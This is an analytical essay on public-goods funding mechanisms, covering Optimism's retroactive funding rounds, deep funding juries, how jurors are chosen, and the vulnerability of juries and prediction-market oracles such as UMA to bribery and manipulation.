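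In Round 6, which added randomly selected guest voters, Open Source Observer received 88,000 OP for reports and analysis and 36,000 OP for its data infrastructure, even though the infrastructure had taken much more work. Cervone took this as a sign that voters reward work they can see.

### Choosing among algorithms

*Maximizing the impact of RetroPGF*, an essay written after Round 2, had already proposed that badgeholders give feedback on algorithms instead of individual projects. Optimism tried this in 2025 with two programmes, one for applications and one for developer tools, each with a budget of 8 million OP. Citizens, as Optimism by then called its voters, chose one of three algorithms for each programme, and the winning algorithms began setting monthly rewards.

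Open Source Observer's *S7*, a guide to the developer-tool algorithms, sets out the calculation.

1. Each application gets a starting score based on its transactions, fees and users over the past six months.
2. Each tool gets one based on its published packages and on its stars and copies on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Developers inherit scores from the applications they work on.
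3. Applications pass their scores to the tools they depend on, and developers pass theirs to the tools they contribute to, discuss or star. Something with several links divides its score among them by weight.
4. The software repeats this until the scores settle, then shares out the money in proportion among eligible tools.

A tool was eligible if at least three active applications depended on it or ten of their developers had engaged with it. Open Source Observer blocked some obvious tricks. Splitting a tool into many packages in the same registry did not create extra links, and an application earned nothing by using its own tool. But the first version did not penalize spammy engagement, although giving a star takes almost no effort, and it ignored code that developers had copied instead of importing.

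The three algorithms differed mainly in their weights. Arcturus favoured established tools with many dependents, Bellatrix favoured recent growth, and Canopus favoured tools with active developer communities. For each algorithm, the guide names five past applicants that score well. Ethers.js, OpenZeppelin and wevm are on all three lists, which together name only seven different projects. The vote probably mattered more to projects further down, but the shared data and method had already determined much of the result near the top.

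The Optimism Foundation ended the experiment after one season. According to *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8*, badgeholders found it hard to understand the technical trade-offs, and many chose the algorithm under which their favourite projects did best, which brought back many of the problems of voting on projects. Open Source Observer would maintain the algorithms under the Foundation's oversight, and citizens would vote only on the programme's budget and scope.

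The Foundation was much happier with the algorithms. Builders liked monthly payments, and some trusted data more than subjective scores. The Foundation also reported better accuracy, but there was no agreed set of correct answers to measure it against. Growth figures don't establish accuracy either. Between January and June 2025, deposits in the applications that had sought funding rose by about $800 million, but this was entirely due to Uniswap and Morpho. Deposits in the other leading recipients fell by a total of $235 million. Even if deposits had grown in all of them, that would not show that the algorithm had divided the money well. The organisation that wrote the algorithms also produced the main studies of their effects.

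Some citizens objected to the whole approach. One voted against the applications programme, explaining in *Season 7* that without human review nothing guards against projects whose activity does harm. A better bot filter would catch more faked numbers but not these projects, because an application can have real users and pay real fees while making people worse off.

### Seeing the rule in advance

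Choosing an algorithm, like judging a sample, gives people a small role in steering funding, but the two groups know different things. Optimism's citizens could read the formulas and see how past applicants would have fared, though one voter in *Retro Funding S7* worried that nobody could see the results for current applicants, because projects were still signing up. Deep funding jurors see no formula. The organisers find out afterwards whose answers matched the jury's, and the winning submission may use a method that no juror would have endorsed.

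A juror who hasn't seen the submissions can't pick one because it pays a friend, though she can still favour the friend's project when she gets a question about it. Optimism's citizens, by contrast, could choose an algorithm because it paid a friend. But people can inspect a published formula and repair it. Open Source Observer, for example, changed how it weighted dependencies and added a type of account that it had undercounted. People can also study the formula to raise their own scores, which is harder when the standard is a jury's unpublished opinion.

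The citizens also had only three algorithms to choose from, all by one designer, so they could not get a result that none of the three produced. Deep funding lets anyone enter a submission, but when the submissions agree, its jury cannot choose a different result either.

At the end of 2024, Cervone had proposed a system closer to deep funding. Metrics would suggest the grants, experts would correct them, and the organisers would gradually learn which metrics best matched the experts' judgement. Comparing the metrics with expert judgements would have given the experts influence even if they didn't understand the formula, but the citizens' vote on algorithms left out this step.

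### The pause in 2026

In January 2026, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that the programme would pause for at least 12 months while the organisation focused on business customers and its core software. The Foundation might propose other uses for the roughly 775 million OP still reserved for the programme. *Guide to Season 9* (2026) ruled out new rounds in that season and the next. By August, the programme had committed 81.4 million OP, or 9.5% of its allocation, and *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) forecast no further spending up to April 2027.

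These reasons are mostly strategic, so the pause is little evidence of how well the algorithms scored projects. But according to the budget update, the pause will also allow time to evaluate the money already spent. Late in 2024, during the sixth round, Cervone wrote that there was still no data showing that retroactive funding produces better outcomes.

In June 2026, the Foundation also suspended the Citizens' House, the body the badgeholders had belonged to. By then its members represented networks, applications and users, and *Governance Update #12* cited their low and falling participation as one reason for the suspension.

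## Who should sit on the jury

Optimism changed its method of choosing voters several times before the suspension. Its *Citizens' House History and Evolution* describes an early "web of trust", in which the Foundation picked 24 people and members invited others until there were 146. Optimism added software experts ranked by an algorithm in Round 5 and volunteers drawn by lottery in Round 6. In 2025, membership went to groups with a stake in the network. Deep funding started with invited jurors and then let anyone apply.

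Four tests help in comparing these methods, and no method does well on all of them. The tests are whether the jurors know enough, whether they are independent of the people who get the money, whether they represent the community, and how much it would cost to capture the jury.

| Jurors | Knowledge | Independence | Representativeness | Cost of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected experts | High in their own field | Often low | Low | A few people to win over |
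| Anyone who signs up | Varies | Unknown | Only of people who volunteer | Very low without identity checks |
| People drawn by lottery | Low at first | High if the pool is wide | High if most people accept | High if nobody can fill the pool with fake entrants |
| Token holders | Varies | Low if they also own projects | By wealth, not by person | The price of enough tokens |

### Experts and the software they work on

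In Buterin's example, few badgeholders could judge ethereum.cn, and many of the people able to judge it probably use the site, write for it or know those who do. People who know enough to judge a project therefore tend to be biased about it. In Round 5, more than half of the guest voters and citizens had already received awards from Optimism, according to *Citizenship learnings 2024*.

That round tested whether experts vote differently. Almost 100 developers applied to be guest voters. An algorithm ranked about 74,000 GitHub users by their contributions to the software Optimism runs on, and the organisers invited the 30 highest-ranked applicants. Half of them were in roughly the top 111 overall. As *Retro Funding 5* explains, the organisers also used the algorithm's scores to classify existing citizens as experts or non-experts, and randomly assigned voters to project categories, partly to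 limit conflicts of interest.

Experts were more willing than other voters to favour some projects strongly. Cervone found that they cast 17 of the 22 ballots with the largest differences between projects, although they were only half of the voters. But in the research and development category they voted much like everyone else, and he suspected that even experts had trouble telling those projects apart.

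Whether the experts voted better is less clear. Optimism showed 28 people the guests' allocation and the citizens' allocation without saying which was which, and 70% (about 20 people) preferred the guests'. But 13 of the 28 were guests themselves. If all 13 preferred their own group's allocation, only about seven of the other 15 agreed with them.

Maintainers know their own software best, but they also have the most obvious conflict of interest in judging it. How much the conflict matters depends on the question. When maintainers divide credit among their project's dependencies, the money will leave the project anyway, so they have little reason to cheat unless they also work on one of the dependencies. They have more reason to inflate their project's originality score, because it determines how much money the project keeps. At the GG24 market price, go-ethereum would receive about $10,850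 and keep another $1,085 of it for every 0.1 added to its originality score. Maintainers can also gain by marking down rivals in comparisons between seed repositories.

In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg argues that maintainers who evaluate their own projects and dependencies provide the informed judgement that deep funding needs. This seems right for dependencies. For the other questions, the organisers could stop people from judging their own projects. They would lose little, because the app picks three of the 98 repositories at random for each person's originality scores, so only about 3% of maintainers would draw their own.

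### Open entry and the committee of three

GG24 let anyone with an ENS name act as an evaluator, so the organisers did not choose the jurors. But one person can register several names and sign up repeatedly to gain more influence. Optimism had stricter rules earlier in 2025. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions about Citizenship*, users who wanted to vote needed a history of transactions and proof that they were a real and unique person.

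Open entry also attracted few people. About 50 evaluators took part in GG24, while Gitcoin counted 1,028 donors in the quadratic funding round for the same area of work. The donors were not a representative sample either, since projects can ask their followers to donate.

The operators wanted a filter because anyone could submit answers, so a committee of Coathup, Svenson and Mehta decides which answers count. Any two of the three can vote in a new member, including an ally, over the third's objection. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* does not describe a vote by the evaluators, a fixed term or a right of appeal.

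With so few answers, rejecting one can change the result a lot. The 200 comparisons of seed repositories covered 98 projects, so each project appeared in about four. Suppose four people compare projects A and B, and two say A is worth four times B while the other two say B is worth four times A. Minimizing the squared gaps across all four answers gives the projects equal worth.

| Answers the committee accepts | Value of A compared with B |
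|---|---|
| All four | 1 |
| Both that favour A and one that favours B | 1.6 |
| Only the two that favour A | 4 |
| Only the two that favour B | 0.25 |

The committee could therefore move the result by a factor of 16 just by choosing which of the 50 evaluators' answers to accept. Traders who understand this will try to predict its choices, so the committee's preferences can affect prices before it has rejected any answers.

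The members also have ties to possible recipients. Coathup and Svenson come from the Dev Tools Guild, and the operators carried over the Guild's repositories, among others, from the trial without further checks. Mehta is one of the operators, who added deep funding's own repository to the list. There is no evidence that any of the three has abused the position, but an organiser looking for independent people would probably choose others first.

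The operators defend the committee as a stopgap and have asked for suggestions for a better design. They say that a few well-explained answers are worth more than many unexplained ones. Some filter is necessary, because an unexplained answer from an unknown account may be a random click. The operators also plan to publish the evaluations when the round ends, which will let outsiders check the committee's work.

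A good explanation doesn't always mean a good answer. Filtering answers by their explanations favours people who write well in English and have time to do it, and a language model can now write a convincing case for almost any multiplier. The operators propose to track the share of answers the committee accepts, but that figure would not reveal bias, because a committee could accept 90% and reject mainly those that rate one project poorly. The operators could reveal more by publishing every rejection with its reason and calculating the weights with and without the rejected answers. Committee members could also assess each explanation before they see which project it favours, although many explanations would reveal this.

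Gasquez suggests replacing this kind of gatekeeping with a network of public endorsements. A juror's influence would depend on who vouches for them, and an endorsement would count for less if it came from someone who was not widely trusted or who vouched for too many people. This would make fake accounts less useful. But people tend to vouch for those they know, so the network could also produce a close-knit jury. Optimism's citizens, who had mostly joined by invitation, trusted one another more than its guest voters did.

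### Drawing voters by lottery

Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lottery from a wider population. Nobody has to pick the jurors, and an attacker doesn't know in advance whom to bribe. Optimism tried sortition in November 2024, when it divided 2.4 million OP in Round 6 among projects that had contributed to its governance.

The organisers first sent invitations to randomly chosen followers of Optimism on social media, and only 2% accepted. One forum user said they would have assumed the message was a scam. The organisers then asked for volunteers, and more than 200 people signed up within two days. The organisers drew 76 of these volunteers by lottery as guest voters alongside the 102 citizens. According to Optimism's *Retro Funding Round 6*, 60 of the guests and 78 of the citizens cast ballots.

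Citizens and guests distributed money about equally unevenly overall, though citizens tended to make somewhat larger differences between projects. But Cervone (2024), in *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)*, found that the two groups had very different preferences about which projects deserved the money and how to divide it between categories. Citizens gave more to the main councils and commissions, while guests gave more to other leadership work. Their preferences were mostly similar in the two other categories, which covered tools and analysis. The clearest exception was Cervone's own organisation, which was one of the recipients.

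Optimism later reported no significant differences between citizens and the community sample. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cervone. Each voter judged only one of three categories, so each category had about 20 guests and 26 citizens. With groups that small, even a large difference may not be statistically significant.

In another blind poll, respondents judged whose allocation was more accurate. Citizens and employees of the Optimism Foundation preferred the citizens' allocation. The 100 leading delegates, who vote on behalf of token holders, preferred the guests'. Only 18 citizens and 16 of the delegates answered, so the poll is weak evidence for either side. The result also depended on which group answered, which is a problem with using polls to measure accuracy.

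The citizens also decided how much the guests' votes should count, a step Optimism had included in case somebody captured the guest group. They could see what each group's ballots would produce before choosing a weight between 0% and 100%, and the median choice would take effect. *Retro Funding Round 6* (Citizens' House, 2024) records that 28 of 48 citizens chose full weight and nine chose 10%. If five of the 28 had chosen a lower weight, the guests' votes would have counted for less. The citizens thus had much the same power over the guests as GG24's committee has over its evaluators, although the citizens were a far larger group and followed a published rule.

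Only people who wanted to take part entered the lottery, so it did not produce a cross-section of Optimism's users. About 26% of the guests worked for organisations that had already received retroactive funding. Optimism concluded that its guests resembled its citizens in many ways, and that both groups were mostly enthusiasts. Volunteer lotteries also need identity checks. If an attacker had added 50 fake volunteers to 200 real ones, about 15 of the 76 places would have gone to the fakes.

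Citizens' assemblies, the randomly selected groups that some governments ask for advice, also have a problem with low acceptance. Devillers, Vrydagh and colleagues studied a panel on transport in Brussels. The organisers invited 8,000 residents, and 377 accepted, just under 5%. Organisers of such panels usually hold a second lottery among those who accept, with quotas to match the population. Optimism could have done something similar, but at a 2% acceptance rate it needed about 3,800 invitations just to fill 76 places, and more to apply quotas.

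Quotas can correct the balance of ages or occupations, but not the differences between people who accept an invitation and people who ignore it. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, list four obstacles to representativeness: low acceptance, small samples, population lists that leave people out, and the effects that group members have on one another. Optimism's list was poor from the start, since a follower on social media may never have used the network. Even a perfect random sample of 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on a yes-no question.

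The other difficulty is that jurors may lack the knowledge to judge some questions. *When Citizens Assemble* (2017) argues that small representative bodies are inadequate for subjects such as climate change and the international monetary system, because ordinary experience doesn't prepare their members to debate some of the issues. It also argues that these subjects are too important to leave to experts, whose view is often too narrow, and recommends an open forum where anyone can contribute and others scrutinise every contribution.

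Governments have used assemblies anyway. Pope reports in *Why isn't everyone doing this?* that the OECD had counted 716 by 2023 and that Germany alone held 58 in 2025. These counts show that assemblies are practical, but not that their members reach good conclusions on technical questions. Assemblies usually give members days of expert evidence and discussion, whereas GG24's operators expected an unpaid evaluator to spend between 2 and 20 minutes on a question. In that time, Ethereum users drawn by lottery could not learn enough about two cryptography libraries to compare them. They could more easily discuss whether security should matter more than attracting new developers.

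More involved people are easier to recruit for longer work. When Optimism randomly invited 50 existing citizens to a deliberation with three live sessions, about half took part. One citizen objected in the forum thread *Retro Funding 5* that random sampling treats citizens as interchangeable, even though some put in a lot of time and others never show up. That objection is fair if the aim is to find the best judges, but an organiser who wants to learn what the whole group wants also needs to hear from people who don't usually show up.

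### Token holders

The case for letting token holders choose is that they gain when the network does well and lose when it does badly. In the simplest system each token carries one vote, so people with more at stake have more say.

Owning tokens gives most holders little reason to study the question. Suppose better grants would raise the total value of a token by $1 million, and it takes $200 worth of time to work out which grants are better. If their vote decided the result, someone with 0.001% of the tokens would gain $10, and someone with 5% would gain $50,000. Only large holders therefore have a good reason to do the work. Concentrated ownership makes token voters more careful but less representative, because a few large holders may be able to decide the result together.

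*Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* describes a similar tension between votes and experts. People who vote on their preferences may stay uninformed because learning isn't worth their time, while expert evaluation concentrates power and lacks a democratic mandate. Token voting can have both problems, with uninformed small holders and a few powerful large ones.

Large holders may also care more about their own investments than about the public benefit. A library that supports every blockchain could be very valuable to the public but do little for the price of one token. Some holders have invested in the projects asking for money.

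Optimism tried to base representation on more than token holdings. From 2025, it admitted three groups to the Citizens' House: the networks built with its software, the applications that run on them, and their users. Optimism's *Eligibility Framework and Principles* says the criteria are meant to empower "those with the most at stake". Each application had one vote within its group, whatever its size, which limited the influence of the largest. But the networks and applications with the most at stake likely included those seeking money.

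It is hard to tell how far such representatives vote for the interest they represent. In an earlier experiment, people who worked for networks and protocols seemed to express their own preferences instead of their employers'. Optimism also found a cluster of voters who wanted larger budgets for work less directly connected to its growth. These voters tended to have less technical expertise and to have received more money in Round 6. They may have voted to protect their income, or they may have received the money because they had long done work they believed in.

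### Dividing the work

Yeung and colleagues suggest separating analysts, who research a project in depth, from judges, who read the analysis and decide. A question takes 30 hours of work if ten judges each research it for three hours, but less than four if one analyst spends three hours on it and ten judges spend five minutes each. Users drawn by lottery could then serve as judges even if they couldn't read the code.

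Ten judges who read the same analysis will all miss whatever the analyst missed, so they add less independent information than ten separate researchers. The analyst also chooses what evidence the judges see, just as Van Nostrand's forecasters chose some of the evidence she read. Two analysts with opposing interests, like the lawyers in a trial, would reduce this risk but double the cost of the research.

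They also suggest giving priority to scores on which specialists and generalists agree. That would reduce the influence of a specialist promoting a friend's project or a generalist who has misunderstood the question, but it would also discard some of the specialists' most useful knowledge. For example, it would give less weight to the experts' enthusiasm for go-ethereum in Round 5. Well-known projects would probably do well, because both groups have heard of them.

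The rule would also shift some control from the jurors to the models. If a disputed comparison counts for less in the scoring, a model is penalised less for getting it wrong, so the jury would constrain the models least on the questions where humans disagree. An organiser who wanted to keep humans in control could instead ask more jurors when the first ones disagree.

A third option is to keep the groups' answers apart, as Gasquez's separate lists of weights for developers, funders and users would. He says the lists could be combined and each list's curators could earn a percentage of the money. Suppose a group focused on security would give a library 30% and one focused on innovation would give it 10%. A funder who counts the first group for 60% and the second for 40% would give it 22%. Somebody still has to choose the 60% and 40%, but everyone can see the choice. Each group's influence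 is much harder to see when it depends on how many of its members happened to join a single jury.

### Whose values count

Optimism came to divide decisions into predictions and measurements, which experts could handle, and preferences, which needed a broad group of stakeholders. *Announcing Guest Voter Participation in Season 7* explains that voters in the 2025 algorithm vote would define what counts as impact instead of measuring it, so the organisers did not select guests for expertise. But they invited up to three contributors from each of the leading recipients of the previous three rounds, so people who had done well under the old definitions of impact would help choose the new one.

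To decide how much more one project matters to Ethereum than another, a deep funding juror needs both knowledge of what the software does and a view of what Ethereum is for. Expertise gives a juror authority on the first but not the second. A client developer may know exactly what would happen if a library disappeared, but have no better claim than an ordinary user to decide whether reliability matters more than low fees.

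Choosing the judged questions at random doesn't correct for an unrepresentative jury, because it samples questions, not people. Suppose client developers make up 40% of a community but 80% of its jury. They would give client software 60% of the money, and everybody else would give it 30%. The community's average is then 42%, but the jury's is 54%. If the jury answers ten times as many questions, the organisers will only get a more precise estimate of the jury's 54%. The model that wins the contest will reproduce that figure across the whole list. On GG24's budget of $350,000, the 12-point difference comes to $42,000.

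The organisers could correct the balance by giving each client developer's answer a weight of 0.5 and every other juror's a weight of 3. In a jury of 50, however, the ten jurors who aren't client developers would have 60% of the total weight, and the jury's answers would be only about as precise as those of 25 equally weighted people. Those ten also may not be typical of the people they represent. To use these weights, the organisers would need to know who the jurors were and to have decided what a balanced jury would look like.

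Outsiders cannot check whether a secret jury is balanced. Yeung and colleagues want to hide jurors' identities from traders. Gasquez notes that nobody guarantees the diversity of the secret pool, and would prefer public jurors with reputations. Organisers could partly satisfy both sides by publishing the number of jurors from each kind of work before trading starts and the jurors' names after the market settles.

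The harder problem is deciding who belongs to the community. The community could mean the people who write Ethereum's software, those who use it, those who own its currency, or the funders. Optimism's rules for 2025 required users to have made their first transaction before June 2024 and to have made at least two a month in three of the previous six months. A rule like that is easy to check, but it leaves out newcomers and occasional users. In deep funding, it would also leave out many people who write general-purpose libraries, who may never have used Ethereum even though it depends on their code.

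GG24's operators wanted an alternative to "a centralized committee arbitrarily deciding who gets how much", and hoped that people would accept the result as they accept an election they have lost. But an election gets much of its authority from letting everyone affected vote, which deep funding doesn't do. The operators themselves say that deep funding measures "predicted expert judgment", while quadratic funding measures "community preference". The funders assigned $350,000 to deep funding and $200,000 to quadratic funding, so they had already decided how much each group's values would count before any juror answered a question.

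## Bribery, insider manipulation and large token holders

Whoever sits on the jury, a small sample makes each juror's answers valuable to people with money at stake. Each answer settles bets and helps choose the model whose answers apply to the questions that no juror saw. If the jury judges ten questions with equal stakes, for example, each verdict settles a tenth of the traders' money. Halving the sample doubles both effects, but it doesn't make a juror more expensive to bribe. GG24's evaluators had given about 490 answers by the time of the operators' status report, an average of one for about every $714 of the $350,000 budget.

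A single answer can change who wins a contest. Suppose two models differ by a factor of two on one comparison, and a bribed juror answers 999 where an honest one would have said 4. Under the trial's scoring, this shifts the gap between the models' total penalties by 7.7, which over 200 comparisons is enough to overturn a lead of 0.038 in the average penalty. Good models may be that close, since a list that is wrong by a factor of 1.25 on every comparison scores only 0.05 worse than a perfect one. Huber loss would reduce the effect but not remove it.

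### When a bribe pays

An attack is worth attempting if

gain from the changed result > bribes + expected penalty.

Suppose five jurors each say what share of $350,000 a project deserves, and the project receives the median share. Honest jurors would say 3%, or $10,500. If the project bribes three jurors $1,000 each to say 6%, it gets $21,000, a gain of $10,500. There is a 20% chance that somebody exposes the deal and the project loses the whole $21,000. After subtracting $3,000 in bribes and an expected penalty of $4,200, the project has an expected profit of $3,300. The attack would lose money on average if the chance of exposure were above about 36%. With 15 jurors, the project would have to bribe eight, and the attack would lose money on average even at 20%.

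Traders can gain from a bribe too, because anyone who holds the project's tokens profits when the jury's figure rises. If the trader is an outsider, the organisers have no grant to take back. In GG24 there was so little trading that the grants were worth more than the potential trading profits.

Insiders could trade on what they know without bribing anyone. Jurors know their own answers before the market settles, and the organisers who review the answers know all of them. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* contains no rule against such trading and gives no sign that anyone has done it.

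### Jurors who earn money for agreeing

Some blockchain systems pay jurors for voting with the majority. The idea is that jurors who can't confer will expect each other to tell the truth, and so will tell it themselves. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a weakness in this arrangement that Andrew Miller found.

Suppose the true answer is no, and each juror who votes with the majority earns $50. An attacker promises $51 to each juror who votes yes, payable only if yes loses.

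| | You vote no | You vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote no | $50 | $51, from the attacker |
| Most others vote yes | $0 | $50 |

Voting yes pays a juror more, however the others vote. If all the jurors follow their financial interest, yes wins and the attacker pays nothing. With eleven jurors, the attacker would owe at most $255, to five jurors who voted yes and lost.

The argument assumes that jurors care only about money, trust the attacker to pay and can prove how they voted. Buterin accepted that jurors may be altruistic enough for such systems to work in practice, but he didn't want to rely on it. He considered three defences.

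- Jurors can put down deposits and lose them if they end up in the minority. With a $1,000 deposit, the attacker has to promise more than $1,050 and show that the money is there. A successful attack still costs nothing.
- A later jury can decide which earlier jurors deserve payment. The attacker then has to corrupt every later round as well, but if jurors expect even one distant round to fall, the incentive to go along spreads back to the earlier ones.
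- Jurors can agree to split their votes so that the truth narrowly wins and some of them collect the bribe. Each juror then does better by switching to the bribed side, and the agreement collapses.

A follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015), states the general problem that an attack is free once the attacker is big enough to succeed.

GG24's evaluators earned nothing for agreeing with each other, so this attack doesn't apply to them. But they had no deposits to lose, so an ordinary bribe only had to outweigh their conscience and their concern for their reputation.

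### Random juries, appeals and secrecy

Kleros, which ran the film market, combines several defences in its main business, an online court. *Accord* (2026), a proposal for a similar court on another blockchain, describes how Kleros works. Prospective jurors stake Kleros's token in a subcourt, and the software draws a jury from them with chances proportional to stake. Jurors submit sealed votes and reveal them later. Those who chose the winning answer share the fees and take the stakes of those who didn't.

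Each appeal doubles the jury and adds one, so a jury of 3 grows to 7, then 15, then 31. The number of jurors a briber has to win over rises from 2 to 4, then 8, then 16. The draw also limits large token holders. If each seat is drawn separately, someone with a quarter of the staked tokens would hold a majority on about 16% of 3-person juries but less than 2% of 15-person ones.

It is less clear that the answers are right. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) pointed out that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate, so it was a conjecture that its jurors converge on the truth. Taking stakes from the minority would also work badly for deep funding, because a security specialist who honestly values an obscure library would lose her stake whenever most jurors had never heard of it.

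A random draw protects a jury only if nobody can influence the random number. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a working market in bribes for biasing Ethereum's source of randomness. Even slight influence helps an attacker. If a jury judges 5% of questions, an attacker who can reject one draw and take the next can raise a particular question's chance of being judged to almost 10%, or cut it to 0.25%.

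Secret selection makes jurors harder for bribers to find. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022) describes such a scheme for judges who rule on reversing blockchain payments. Each judge learns only of their own selection and can't prove it to anyone. The names are published after the vote, with proof that the selected judges were the ones who voted. Secret ballots give stronger protection, because a juror who can't prove how she voted can take a bribe and still answer honestly.

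### Polymarket and the holders of UMA tokens

On Polymarket, where traders bet on news events, large sums can depend on a vote. Anyone can propose a market's result by putting up a bond, and anyone can challenge the proposal. After a second challenge, holders of a token called UMA vote on the result, with one vote per token, and those on the losing side lose part of their stake. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, counted 354 such votes in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had needed one in the previous 12 months.

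The best-known dispute came in March 2025, over whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the US before April. The market had about $7 million in trading volume. According to CryptoRank, its rules called for official information from both governments. There was no agreement, but the token holders voted yes. *Accord* puts one holder's share of the voting power at about 25%. CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reported that Polymarket defended the voting process. Polymarket conceded that the market had settled too soon and that no deal had been confirmed, but it denied that this was a "market failure" and gave no refunds.

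This is the strongest case for manipulation, because even Polymarket thought the facts didn't yet support a yes. But a holder with 25% needs other people's votes to win, and the published accounts don't show that this one had bet on yes or paid anyone. Other voters may simply have followed the large holder. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) notes that people may be afraid to vote for the truth when a large holder visibly backs a different answer. It also found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes.

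A much larger dispute that summer was mostly about what counts as a suit. Traders put about $240 million through a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear one. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* says the BBC and other outlets called his outfit at a NATO summit a suit, and the first result was yes. According to Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, the token holders changed it to no on the grounds that a similar outfit had once been ruled "not a suit". Many traders hated the ruling, but people can honestly disagree about what a suit is. Bloomberg's *Polymarket is struggling with a $59 million bet about itself* (2025) reported that in December 2025 traders were arguing over a $59 million market on whether Polymarket had launched its own US platform.

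There is better evidence for conflicts of interest than for false rulings. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that a Wall Street Journal investigation linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the result. Devor randomly sampled 50 votes and found such voters in 36 of them, so the two analyses probably counted different things. In all 36, the voters sided with their own bets. Honest voting could also produce this pattern, since someone who believes the answer is yes would both bet on yes and vote for it.

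UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes hadn't changed any of the outcomes. Polymarket says the penalty for losing deters dishonest votes. A UMA voter known as Scout, whom a community group removed over manipulation allegations, admitted to voting on markets while holding bets in them. Scout argued that people without a bet don't know enough to judge. Deep funding has much the same problem, since it needs jurors who are informed but independent.

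The penalties also look small compared with the bets. Devor reports that all UMA tokens were worth about $46 million, so half would cost $23 million at the market price, although buying that many would push the price up. In April 2026 alone, UMA votes settled about 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume, according to a Bloomberg analysis summarised in CryptoRank's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*. Volume counts every trade, so an attacker could win much less than that, but the winnings may still exceed what a few large holders would lose.

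*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that a vote should go ahead only if the stake needed to control it is at least as large as the gain from a false result. Anyone could appeal to a trusted reviewer, who would take the stakes of people who voted for a false answer. In simulations on past Polymarket disputes, 99% of the markets that met the rule needed at most about $120 in voter rewards under the baseline assumptions. However, the reviewer has to be able to tell that an answer is false. In deep funding, a reviewer couldn't tell whether a juror gave a library 6% because of a bribe or out of honest admiration.

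### The rules through 2026

After the Ukraine vote, Polymarket promised clearer rules. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a newer version of the oracle that can restrict who proposes results, and counts 1,549 clarifications that market creators added to their rules. Both changes could prevent honest mistakes, such as the premature proposals that caused more than half of the challenges Liu and colleagues studied, but neither affects who votes.

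Polymarket can also influence the vote by issuing clarifications. In March 2026, a $12 million market asked whether Donald Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, that month. Trump said he had, and the price of "yes" reached 96.5% after a voter with about 10% of the votes announced support for it in a chatroom. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to "no". Polymarket's reading of the evidence seems to have decided the result, even though token holders cast the votes.

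Polymarket issued a similar statement in another dispute over wording, this time in a $60 million market on whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin by the end of May. Strategy had, but it didn't disclose the sale until 1 June, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026). In June, traders argued over whether an interim agreement between the US and Iran counted as a "permanent" peace. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* reported that more than 99% of the voting power backed yes while voting was still open.

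Bigger reforms have been slow. Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, paused the changes it had promised to UMA's governance, CryptoRank reports. *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) describes an October test of a new system with "modular oracles", which may make UMA easier to replace. Polymarket's separate US platform doesn't use UMA. But the main exchange still used the old process in early December, when a contract about the wallets of bitcoin's inventor went to final review after two challenges (EconoTimes, *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*, 2026).

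### Projects that buy their own tokens

In GG24 the market prices set the grants, so a funded project can raise its grant without bribing anyone, by buying its own token and pushing up the price. The operators reply that this only makes the market more rewarding for everyone else. In their example, a project buys its UP token until its originality score reaches 1. The evaluators then give it 0.8, so the project loses up to 20 cents per token and the holders of DOWN tokens profit.

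This reply leaves out the grant. Suppose a project's seed token trades at 3 cents, which gives the project 3% of the $350,000, or $10,500. The project buys tokens until the price is 6 cents, paying 4.5 cents on average, and its grant doubles. If the jury then decides on 3%, the project loses 1.5 cents per token. It would have to buy 700,000 tokens before its losses cancelled the extra $10,500. Those tokens would cost $31,500, which is 21 times the $1,500 that all GG24's traders had placed by the time of the status report. If $1,500 were enough to double the price, the project would lose $500 on the tokens and gain $10,500 in grant money.

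In a busier market, other traders would sell to the project and push the price back down. But a trader who doesn't already own the token has to buy a full set of 98 for $1, sell the inflated one for 6 cents and keep the rest. If the jury gives the project 3%, the remaining tokens pay 97 cents on an outlay of 94, a profit of about 3% that in GG24 she wouldn't receive until the end of the next grant round. The operators' reply works better for originality scores. If a project pushes UP to 95 cents, DOWN costs 5 cents and pays 20 cents when the evaluators give a score of 0.8.

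Gasquez suspects that buying at the last minute might be profitable. If the organisers read the prices at a fixed moment, a project can buy just before then, and anyone who sells to the project afterwards makes money without changing the grant. Averaging prices over a longer period would largely prevent this. With a 30-day average, keeping the price at 6 cents for one hour would add only about $15 to the grant.

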